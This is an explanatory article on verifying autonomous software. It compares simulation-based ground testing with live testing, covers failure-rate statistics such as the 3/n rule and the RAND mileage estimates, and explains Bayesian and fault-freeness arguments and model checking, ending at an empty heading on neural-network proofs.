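# Simulation-Based versus Real-World Testing for Verifying Autonomous Software

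## What is being verified, and how do the two ways of testing differ?

Autonomous software chooses actions in a changing environment without a person approving each one. Examples include the programs that land spacecraft on Mars, the programs that drive taxis with nobody behind the wheel, and some phone assistants. Engineers have two broad ways to find out whether such software works. They can test it before use, mostly against simulators, which are programs that imitate the sensors, machinery and surroundings the software will encounter. Or they can release it, watch how it behaves and correct it as they go.

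For spacecraft, *ground testing* means all testing of the software before a given flight or manoeuvre. *Live testing* means learning about software from its behaviour while it serves real users or acts among the public. Space missions rely more on ground testing and consumer companies more on live testing, though both do some of each.

### Faults, failures and how often they matter

Engineers distinguish a defect in a program from the trouble it causes, though either can be called a "bug" in everyday speech. They use terms defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a mistaken line of code. Suppose a program divides by the car's speed.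 The fault exists from the day someone writes that line, but it stays dormant until the car stops and the speed is zero. The division then produces an invalid result, which is an error, and a failure follows only if that result reaches the brakes.

Because faults can lie dormant, their number is a poor guide to how well a program will serve. The useful measure is the failure rate, the probability of failure per demand, hour or mile. A demand is one occasion on which the software must work, such as a flight, a trip or a request. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies these ideas from older software engineering to language models and cites a classic study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults observed in that study each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a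 hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

How often a fault strikes depends on the use as well as on the code. The operational distribution describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. In the simplest case, where the software either always fails or never fails in a given situation *x*, the failure rate per demand is a weighted sum:

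failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of demands that present situation *x*, and f(x) is 1 if the software fails there and 0 if it does not. For example, a robotaxi's software might fail only at flooded junctions. If one trip in a thousand includes a flooded junction in a rainy city, and one in a hundred thousand does in a desert city, the same software fails a hundred times as often per trip in the rainy city. A test without standing water would reveal no failures for either city.

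Tests also differ in purpose, and Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing is meant to find failures and let engineers remove the faults behind them, so it favours cases that are hard or suspected of causing failures. Acceptance testing is done as if the software were already in use, to judge whether the evidence supports a stated failure rate. Difficult simulated cases may be excellent for debugging and still give no estimate of the failure rate, unless testers correct for how rarely those cases occur in operation.

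The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Lecture slides from RIT, an American technical university, reproduce a rule of thumb by John Musa, an engineer who helped to found the study of software reliability. A failure that costs ten dollars may happen once every ten hours of operation. One that kills one or two people should happen no more than once in a million hours, or 114 years, and one that kills hundreds no more than once in 114,000 years. These targets count the total hours across all copies of the software, so a fleet of 4,000 cars driving around the clock would reach a million hours in about ten days.

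A low failure rate also presupposes agreement on what counts as a failure. Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation, and NASA's software engineering handbook puts the difference as a pair of questions. Verification asks "Did we build the product right?", meaning whether the software meets its specification. Validation asks "Did we build the right product?", meaning whether the specified behaviour is what the world requires. A specification might tell a car to stop whenever a person stands in the road ahead. Verification checks that it stops. Validation asks whether stopping is right when the person is a police officer waving traffic through. (People also use "verification" loosely for the whole effort of showing that software is fit for use.)

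Avizienis and colleagues count it as a failure when software departs from its specification and also when it follows an inadequate one. Simulation is better suited to catching the first kind of failure. The people who build a simulator often share the beliefs about the world that went into the specification, and if those beliefs are wrong, the software can pass every test. Live use tests both the specification and the code against real conditions.

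### From pure simulation to live use

*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulated test as having four parts: a subject, an environment, a task and an "oracle", the rule for deciding whether the subject behaved as it should. In simulation, the engineer picks all four, and the simulator records exactly where every object was. In live use, the public picks the environment and the task, so engineers get the true distribution of operating conditions without extra effort, but they may have to work out from recordings whether a failure occurred.

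A range of mixed settings lies between these two. *In-the-loop testing* runs the real software, hardware or vehicle against a simulated environment that reacts to it. When the software brakes, the simulated car slows, and the next simulated camera image shows the obstacle slightly farther away than it would have been without braking. Replaying a recorded drive lacks this feedback because the software's decisions can't change the recording. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, defines the usual names for the steps, from model-in-the-loop to vehicle-in-the-loop. The table adds the two physical settings that follow.

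| Setting | Typically real | Typically simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | The driving logic, as a mathematical model, and everything around it |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Sensors, vehicle, road and traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and some physical parts, such as the car's control computer | Sensor signals, vehicle motion, road and traffic |
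| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software and a moving vehicle | Some or all of what the vehicle senses |
| Closed track | The whole vehicle, its sensors and the ground under it | Usually nothing, though engineers stage the traffic |
| Live use | Everything | Nothing |

The word "typically" is necessary because the labels don't show which parts of a test are real. The survey instead describes each experiment by six components, any of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the steering and braking, and the computer with its driving software. Because these two categories can be too coarse, *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2019) adds a middle one, "emulated", for physical stand-ins such as an inflatable car on a test track. A radar may register the inflatable car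 differently from both a steel car and a simulated one.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports tests of driving software for a model car in four settings. The car had a camera and a depth sensor and drove on indoor tracks. In the software-in-the-loop setting, a simulator produced the images and carried out the driving commands, without a physical car. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, the physical car moved, but its software received only simulated images. Cameras at the edges of the track measured the car's position, which the simulator used to generate the next image. The mixed-reality setting added virtual obstacles to the car's real camera images, and the real-world setting used only real images and obstacles. In all four, the driving software ran on a workstation beside the track to keep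 computing delays equal, so even the real-world runs did not use the onboard computer that a finished car would have.

Spacecraft engineers use a similar range. According to *Using simulation*, a University of York guide to testing satellites, the most realistic ground tests include as much of the actual satellite as possible and simulate only what cannot be reproduced on the ground, such as orbital motion and some sensor and thruster behaviour. One common arrangement is the "flatsat", in which the satellite's components are spread out on a bench. Operators command it through a weakened radio link, which they switch on and off to imitate the satellite passing over a ground station. Under NASA's handbook, a high-fidelity simulation typically has the exact processor, timing, memory size and interfaces of the target system.

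York's guide also describes a trial of software for spotting wildfires from orbit. Engineers fed real satellite pictures of Oregon into the processing hardware at the pace of an actual pass, one frame every five seconds. This let them check whether the software recognised the fires and whether it finished each frame before the next arrived. They could not have checked the timing on an office computer that ran slower or faster than that hardware.

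Space engineers have no full equivalent of the closed track. They can test real hardware in the laboratory, but they cannot reproduce the whole environment of space there, and York's guide concludes that testing before launch is necessarily incomplete.

### One judgement or many

A one-shot event is a phase, such as a planetary landing, that cannot be repeated and on which the whole mission depends. Before it begins, engineers have to judge that the software, the hardware it commands, the settings loaded into it, and the simulators that supplied the evidence are all ready. Under NASA's handbook, teams that cannot test on the real platform should check the simulation's fidelity before relying on it.

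Getting every step right is harder than it may look. Suppose a landing needs a hundred steps to work in succession, and each works 999 times in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that all hundred work is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, so about one landing in ten would fail. Designers can reduce this risk with fault tolerance, for example a second sensor that takes over when the first malfunctions, so that a fault need not become a failure. But the backup and the software that decides when to use it must then be judged ready too. Engineers also can't use what they learn about the software during a landing to fix it in time for that landing.

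Live testing lets the developer judge the software in small steps. Before each step, the developer has to decide only that the software is good enough for that step, that failures will be noticed, and that the step can be reversed. For example, if a fault spoils one request in 10,000 in an app that receives a million requests a day, a company that gives the new version to 1% of users can expect about one failure a day. That is enough to notice within a week or so, and few enough that the company can apologise to the users affected. This method would not reveal a fault that ruins one landing in 10,000, because there is only one landing.

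Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expands its service this way. In September 2026 it began gradually opening driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By the end of October it operated in 15 American cities (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). A shortage of cars would also produce a gradual opening, so the pace alone does not prove that safety evidence sets it. Waymo can still stop after each step, which a lander cannot do during its descent.

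### Four systems side by side

A few quantities account for the practical differences. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, as Stumpf reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In November a spokesperson said the service provided over half a million trips a week, or more than 70,000 a day, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. Data from California's regulator, which Hubbard analyses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), show about 51,000 trips a day in that state alone in September. Among phone apps, Google's assistant Gemini has reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, or 16 times a day.

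| | Mars lander | Orbiting spacecraft | Robotaxi | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | The mission | From one lost image to the mission | From a delayed trip to deaths | Usually a wrong answer or a second try |
| Number of copies | One | One, or a constellation | About 4,000 | Up to a billion users |
| Demands per day | One landing, ever | 16 orbits, with many decisions in each | Over 70,000 trips | Millions of requests |
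| Chance to intervene | None during descent: radio signals take minutes to arrive | While in radio contact | Staff can halt the service, but not avert a crash seconds away | The user can ignore the result; the company can switch a feature off |
| Chance to repair | Before the descent only | Software by radio; hardware hardly ever | Software remotely; the car at a depot | A new version |

An orbiting spacecraft has much in common with a robotaxi, so the columns do not divide neatly into space and consumer products. Engineers can send a spacecraft new software after launch. Most missions begin with a commissioning period, when operators can make such changes, according to the University of York guide. The guide still advises treating a spacecraft as effectively complete at launch, because later changes are usually costly or impossible. Even so, a satellite team that switches on a new image-sorting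 program and studies its first week of output is learning from live use.

Consumer companies also test their software before releasing it. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one expert at each of nine companies that develop or test automated driving. Nearly all described in-the-loop testing that ran from models to whole vehicles, and used proving grounds and public roads to learn what the earlier settings could not show. They did not always move through the settings in order, and they returned to simulation when the software or the list of scenarios changed. Nine experts, most of them contacts of the researchers, are not a representative sample of the industry. But a broader survey, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), also found that most practitioners rely on simulation with feedback before they put a system on the road, because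 physical tests are expensive and complicated.

The main distinction is whether engineers can both continue a project after a failure and learn from what went wrong. If a spacecraft loses contact during a descent, the mission ends, and engineers may also have too little data to determine why. If a satellite mislabels a cloud as smoke, the program continues, and engineers can study the image and try a correction on another orbit. A single mission can include both situations, since engineers can test and fix software during months of routine flight but not during the landing that follows.

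After a fatal crash, a robotaxi company still has its fleet, its recordings and the means to change its software, so it can continue the project and learn from the failure, but the death can't be undone. Developers therefore have reason to treat some situations on an ordinary street much as a space agency treats a landing, which has to work the first time. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed use simulation for rare and hazardous situations, as well as to run large numbers of tests.

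## How much does a long run without failures prove?

A long run without failures can rule out a high failure rate, but it cannot show whether the software will never fail or just fails too rarely to have done so yet. The arithmetic is the same for simulated landings and real taxi trips, so counting successes has these limits in both ground testing and live testing.

### The 3/n rule

Call the probability of failure per demand *p*, and suppose that *n* demands have passed without a failure. If the demands are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A high *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high *p*. By convention, engineers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

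(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If software handles n demands without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 successful demands, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the software fails no more than once in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore calls for about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 46,000 to support one in 10,000.

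The approximation is inaccurate when *n* is very small, but the exact equation still works. One successful Mars landing gives p = 0.95, so the engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 95%. Ten successes in a row lower the bound to about 26%. Space agencies land on Mars too rarely to lower it much further, so any long run of landings has to be simulated.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the software meets the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the software would meet it.

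Engineers can still bound the probability of failure per demand if failures occur during the run. One failure in *n* demands supports a 95% upper bound of about 4.7/*n*, and two failures support about 6.3/*n*. These bounds no longer apply if engineers change the software, even to repair the fault, because the result is a different program.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation. It starts from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without causing a death.

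A car only somewhat safer than the average driver would probably fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average driver would cause three deaths over that distance on average, and would have a 5% chance of causing none. Even a car twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance of causing none.

A developer could instead accept some deaths and try to show that they happen less often than with human drivers. That takes far more driving, because the difference between the two death counts has to be larger than chance would explain. If automated cars are 20% safer, they would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. A count that averages 43 commonly varies by six or seven either way, so a test of this length has only an even chance of showing the improvement with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80%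 takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. If the cars are only 5% safer, the same 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
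| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the human rate is known and fixed. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The table also shows that driving can settle the question for crashes long before it can for deaths. A developer who infers few deaths from few crashes has to assume, without evidence from the mileage, that automated cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes.

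### Software that may fail once in ten billion hours

Aviation sets much stricter targets. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what testing would have to achieve for a program that controls an aircraft. Such a program runs in a loop, reading new inputs many times a second. If each input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure, and the program reads *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

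1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

Their example is a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion (10^-9) ten-hour missions. At ten inputs a second, a mission contains 360,000 inputs, so *p* can be no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15. At that rate, the average time to a failure is ten hours divided by 10^-9, or 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 10^6 hours, or 114 years. Even then, a single failure is weak evidence about a rate. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as many hours without a failure.

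The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because small risks accumulate across a fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that with a similar target of 10^-9 failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Each aircraft carries several critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

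Having three teams write separate versions of a program and letting the majority decide is not a reliable shortcut to proving that a system rarely fails, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Such a system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could measure the first rate and calculate the second from it, but the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Testers also can't easily confirm that their own versions fail independently, because if the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing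 would probably reveal no joint failure.

### What a large fleet changes

Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely let anyone test more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Consumer companies can test many more because their customers pay for the copies. For a phone app that handles a million requests a day, three days without a failure can support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. RAND's fleet of 100 cars is now small compared with Waymo's roughly 4,000, which would cover 275 million miles in about four months if driven around the clock at RAND's average speed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calculates that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

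Large fleets gather evidence faster, but they expose the public to the risk while they do. A company whose cars are as dangerous as the average driver should expect three deaths over 275 million miles, and more if the cars are worse. Airliners also carry passengers before this kind of evidence exists. A contributor to a 2015 discussion on that mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, estimates that the critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a failure rate of about 10^-8 per hour. That took hundreds of millions of hours in service, but the maker of a new airliner has to satisfy regulators before it enters service.

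Software in a larger fleet also has to meet a higher standard. If the number of cars doubles and the failure rate per mile stays the same, the number of crashes doubles too. If the public will not accept more crashes each year, the failure rate has to fall as the fleet grows.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them will work for two hours. If the program slowly fills its memory, for example, every copy could run for an hour without failing, and all of them could fail a few hours later.

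### An even chance of lasting as long again

The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate, but people who rely on software usually want to know how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this question with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor states how plausible each failure rate seems before the test (the "prior") and then revises that judgement using the results.

They began with an assessor who knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the weight on each rate becomes proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that software with that rate would have survived so long. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over these weights gives

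probability of surviving *t* more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure support only an even chance of another thousand. The chance of lasting another ten thousand hours is one in eleven. For a 95% chance of surviving a given period, the test has to run without failure for 19 times as long as that period.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because it gives rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as rates between zero and one. Real assessors know something about the team, the design and similar products, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much prior knowledge could help. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. One prior that allows this conclusion gave the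 program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised the chance by only about four percentage points.

For less extreme targets, prior knowledge can greatly reduce the driving needed. Zhao and colleagues reworked RAND's example with a cautious method that requires only a few beliefs from the assessor and uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable result. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human, the assessor needs to see 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million, because reaching 95% then means moving to odds of 19 to 1 from 1 to 9, rather than from 9 to 1.

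An assessor who starts out confident that the car is safe needs fewer test miles, but a single death greatly increases the number. For a stricter claim, of about four deaths per billion miles, the formula for such an assessor gives roughly 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion after one death. The assessor also needs evidence for that initial confidence, such as thorough checking of a simple backup system that can stop the car.

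Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and held to its main conclusion. They wrote that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but had moved the doubt to the test equipment and to the rule that decides whether each result is correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a universal limit on what engineers can show, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can afford to collect. If they rewrote the paper, they would say more about confidence in a claim and about the probability of perfection, which is the probability that the software contains no fault that could cause the failures in question.

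Some safety systems have failure-rate targets that testing can demonstrate. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because the plant had other protections if it failed. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this rate with high confidence. The original goal had been one in 10,000. Littlewood reports that experts judged the evidence too weak for that figure, then re-examined the plant's wider safety case and found that it needed only one in 1,000.

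### What the count takes for granted

The 3/n rule assumes that the software stays the same, that the demands are independent, that they occur in the same proportions as in real use, and that testers notice every failure. Simulation and live use tend to violate different assumptions.

Keeping the software unchanged is easier in simulation. Engineers can freeze a version and run every test on it before release. A company that updates its cars every few weeks might never collect 275 million miles on one version. Littlewood recommends restarting the count after each repair to safety-critical software, since a repair can introduce a new fault. (Reliability growth models instead project the trend across successive versions, which means trusting that the latest repair did no harm.)

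Independence fails more often in live use. A car approaching a slow lorry makes dozens of decisions about the same lorry, and if the first is right, the rest probably will be too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) therefore calls independence an approximation at best for such successive decisions. If 50,000 decisions were really 500 groups of nearly identical decisions, the bound would be closer to 3 in 500 than to 3 in 50,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model that allows for correlation between successive miles. In that model, consecutive failures require more further driving than the same number of scattered failures.

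Simulated runs can be independent if engineers restart the program and draw new conditions each time. But restarting hides faults that build up over hours of running, which live use would expose.

Live use exposes software to situations in realistic proportions, which engineers have to set themselves in simulation. But those proportions are right only for the place and season in which the software is used. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city with no deaths, and an assessor who is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for it. Under their method, the car still needs to drive about 19 million miles in the second city before the assessor can make the same claim there.

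The bound must be divided by the fraction of failures that testers notice, so if they notice only half, 3/n becomes 6/n. A simulator can check every run automatically, but only against the rule its builders chose, and that rule may be wrong. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. One contributing factor was a requirement that delayed some of the braking systems until both main wheel struts registered the aircraft's weight. The software met its requirements, so it would have passed a test based on them.

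In live use, it is often hard to tell what would have happened without an intervention. If a safety monitor overrules the driving software and brakes, and no crash follows, the monitor may have prevented a crash or reacted to nothing. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct the drive without the braking. Salako and Muhammad show that records which note a failure, but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to be cautious. Phone apps have a simpler problem, since many users who get a wrong answer just try again and don't report it.

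### Does software have a failure rate at all?

Some engineers reject the whole calculation. It makes sense to ask how often metal parts break, because they corrode and crack, and no two are quite alike. But a program does not wear out, and given the same input and internal state, it always produces the same result. In that sense, as Butler and Finelli put it, "software is either correct or incorrect", and a failure rate would be meaningless.

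They also answer the objection. A program receives inputs from an unpredictable world, and nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive. The robotaxi that always fails at flooded junctions behaves consistently, but its passengers still face a risk that depends on the weather. Tudor argued in 2015 that the randomness belongs to the environment and not to the software. Littlewood (2015) replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* by suggesting that we speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair", which seems to meet the objection.

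Daniels and Tudor also object, on more practical grounds, that the probability of failure is seldom the same from one run to the next. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs, but the counter can't go above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and then fails. By the 3/n rule, those successes would have supported a failure rate below one in 20,000, even though the next run was certain to fail. Another imaginary program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for about 35,000 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

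Littlewood and Strigini reply that tests of date-dependent software must sample all the dates on which it will run, and that failing to do so is a textbook mistake. Ladkin (2022) likewise argues in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the examples do not meet the model's conditions. Both replies are correct, but a tester who does not know about the counter has no reason to suspect that the conditions fail, because the 65,535 successes look like any others. Somebody has to examine what data the program keeps between runs to justify counting those successes as evidence of reliability.

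Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on good development practice and on mathematical proof, for which Tudor's company makes tools. They point to nearly 30 years of airline service in which software developed to the aviation industry's standard never caused the loss of a passenger jet by failing to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is also a statistical argument, and that it would still have to show that most of the systems reached the required failure rate and that following the standard was the reason.

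The two sides are closer to agreement on simple protection systems. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a safety interlock that keeps no memory between demands. Littlewood and Strigini defend it for reactor shutdown systems, where demands may be a year apart. A robotaxi carries information from one moment to the next and meets many related situations in a single trip, so its failure-free miles need much more checking before anyone can treat them as independent tests.

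## What does it add to argue that the software has no faults?

Counting failure-free runs can show only that failures are rarer than some limit. Engineers can also inspect the code, check it against its requirements and prove mathematical statements about it. They can then argue that it contains no fault that matters. If they are right, the software will never fail in the ways that concern them.

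Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call it "statistical" to rely on test counts and "perfectionist" to look for evidence that the software has no faults. Only faults that could cause the failures in question count, so landing software that misspells a word in its log can still be perfect. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, people who build or approve life-critical software think like perfectionists, in that they see extra checking as a way to raise the chance that no dangerous fault remains, and seldom as a way to lower a failure rate.

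### One formula for both positions

A failure rate and a probability of perfection are hard to compare directly. Bertolino and Strigini convert both into the probability that the software gets through *T* demands without failing.

Let Pperf be the probability of perfection, and let θ be the failure rate if the software is faulty. Perfect software gets through any number of demands. Faulty software gets through one demand with probability 1 − θ, and through *T* independent demands with probability (1 − θ)^T. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

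P(survive T demands) = Pperf + (1 − Pperf)(1 − θ)^T

Someone who relies on statistics alone sets Pperf to zero. That leaves only (1 − θ)^T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Bertolino and Strigini calculated how fast it shrinks for three systems.

| System | Demands in its lifetime | Survival if θ = 10^-3 | If θ = 10^-7 | If θ = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown system at a nuclear plant (30 years, two demands a year) | 60 | 0.94 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
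| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners (30 years, 300 flights a year each) | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 |
| Critical system in a million cars (10 years, 300 trips a year each) | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of 10^-7 per flight takes 30 million flights without a failure, and that rate would still leave a 30% chance of at least one failure during the airliner's service life. For the mass-market car, even a rate of one in a billion makes a failure somewhere in the fleet almost certain.

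The probability that the software is perfect sets a minimum for these figures. If the car's software has a 90% chance of being perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of completing all 3 billion trips without failure, whatever θ is. To reach 90% from the failure rate alone, the manufacturer would have to show a rate below about 3.5 × 10^-11 per trip. That would take about 85 billion failure-free trips, 28 times as many as the cars will ever make.

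For a planetary lander *T* is 1, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 already gives a 99.9% chance of success, and the floor adds little. But an argument that the software has no faults still helps when engineers don't know how often each situation will occur. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that a failure rate depends on those frequencies, while software without faults works in every situation it was checked for. Engineers who cannot tell how often strong gusts occur at a landing site need only know how strong the gusts can be.

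However, a high probability of perfection does not indicate how badly the software behaves if it is faulty. Software can have a 99% chance of being perfect and still be certain to fail every time if it has a fault. Bertolino and Strigini cite the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test could have revealed it, so they want some realistic testing even where the case for perfection is strong.

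They also think that such a case is justified for few programs. Word processors and telephone exchanges have almost no chance of being free of faults. It is plausible to claim a chance above 90% for a tiny program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and answers yes or no, if engineers have checked it with great effort. It is also plausible to claim this for one kind of failure, such as two programs each waiting forever for the other, if a proof rules that failure out.

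Even then, the figure of 90% needs evidence, such as the share of a company's similar programs that turned out to have no faults. Bertolino and Strigini found that almost nobody collected such statistics, and Strigini and Povyakalo still found them scarce 15 years later. The records are also ambiguous, because a program that has never failed may still contain a fault.

### Searching every state

Engineers can use model checking to produce proofs about particular kinds of failure automatically. A model checker is a program that looks for violations of a stated property in every state that a model of the software can reach.

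Suppose a spacecraft has one program for its camera and another for its radio, and the battery cannot power both devices at once. The programs share a flag that reads "free" or "busy". Each program waits until the flag reads "free", then sets it to "busy" and switches its device on. When it finishes, it switches the device off and sets the flag to "free". The property to check is that the camera and the radio are never on together.

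A state of this model records the position of each program and the reading of the flag. A program can be waiting, ready (it has read "free" but not yet changed the flag) or on. With three positions for each program and two readings of the flag, there are 18 conceivable states. The model checker starts with both programs waiting and the flag free. It lists every state that one step by either program can produce, then every state one step further on, skipping those it has already visited, and tests the property in each. The ninth state it visits violates the property, and the checker prints the path that led there:

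| Step | Camera program | Radio program | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Waiting | Waiting | Free |
| 1 | Ready | Waiting | Free |
| 2 | Ready | Ready | Free |
| 3 | On | Ready | Busy |
| 4 | On | On | Busy |

The radio program read the flag after the camera program had read it but before the camera program changed it. NASA engineers found similar timing faults by model checking part of the Remote Agent spacecraft software. Such faults are hard to catch by testing. If the gap between reading and changing the flag lasts a microsecond, and each program reads the flag about once a second at random moments, the fault will occur about once every six days. A one-hour test would have less than a 1% chance of exposing it.

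The engineers can repair the design by making each program read and change the flag in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The model checker then finds only three reachable states: both programs waiting, only the camera on, and only the radio on. Every step from these states leads to one of them, so in this model the two devices can never be on together, however long the programs run.

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of programs. Twenty programs of the original design sharing one flag have about seven billion conceivable states. Engineers therefore often check a simplified model. A proof about the model applies to the real program only if the model leaves out nothing that matters.

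In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster run a Java program through all its possible executions, so they don't have to build a separate model of it. They apply this only to the component that makes high-level choices, such as where an uncrewed aircraft should fly after a malfunction. That component chooses among a limited number of options. The controls that keep the aircraft level deal with continuously varying quantities, and engineers can analyse these controls mathematically and test them in simulation. Fisher and colleagues prove that the component never chooses an action that leads to danger according to the information it holds. If that information is wrong, the action may still be disastrous. They don't try to prove what will happen in the world, because nobody has an exact model of it.

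The proof about the camera and the radio has similar limits. It does not show that the radio will ever switch on, because nobody stated a property that forbids the camera in the repaired design from switching on again and again while the radio waits. The proof also does not cover a battery weaker than its specification, a third program that ignores the flag, or radiation that changes the flag in memory. Bertolino and Strigini make the general point that a proof relates code to written requirements, both of which are abstract, and cannot guarantee that a physical computer will do what its users need.

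### Proofs about neural networks

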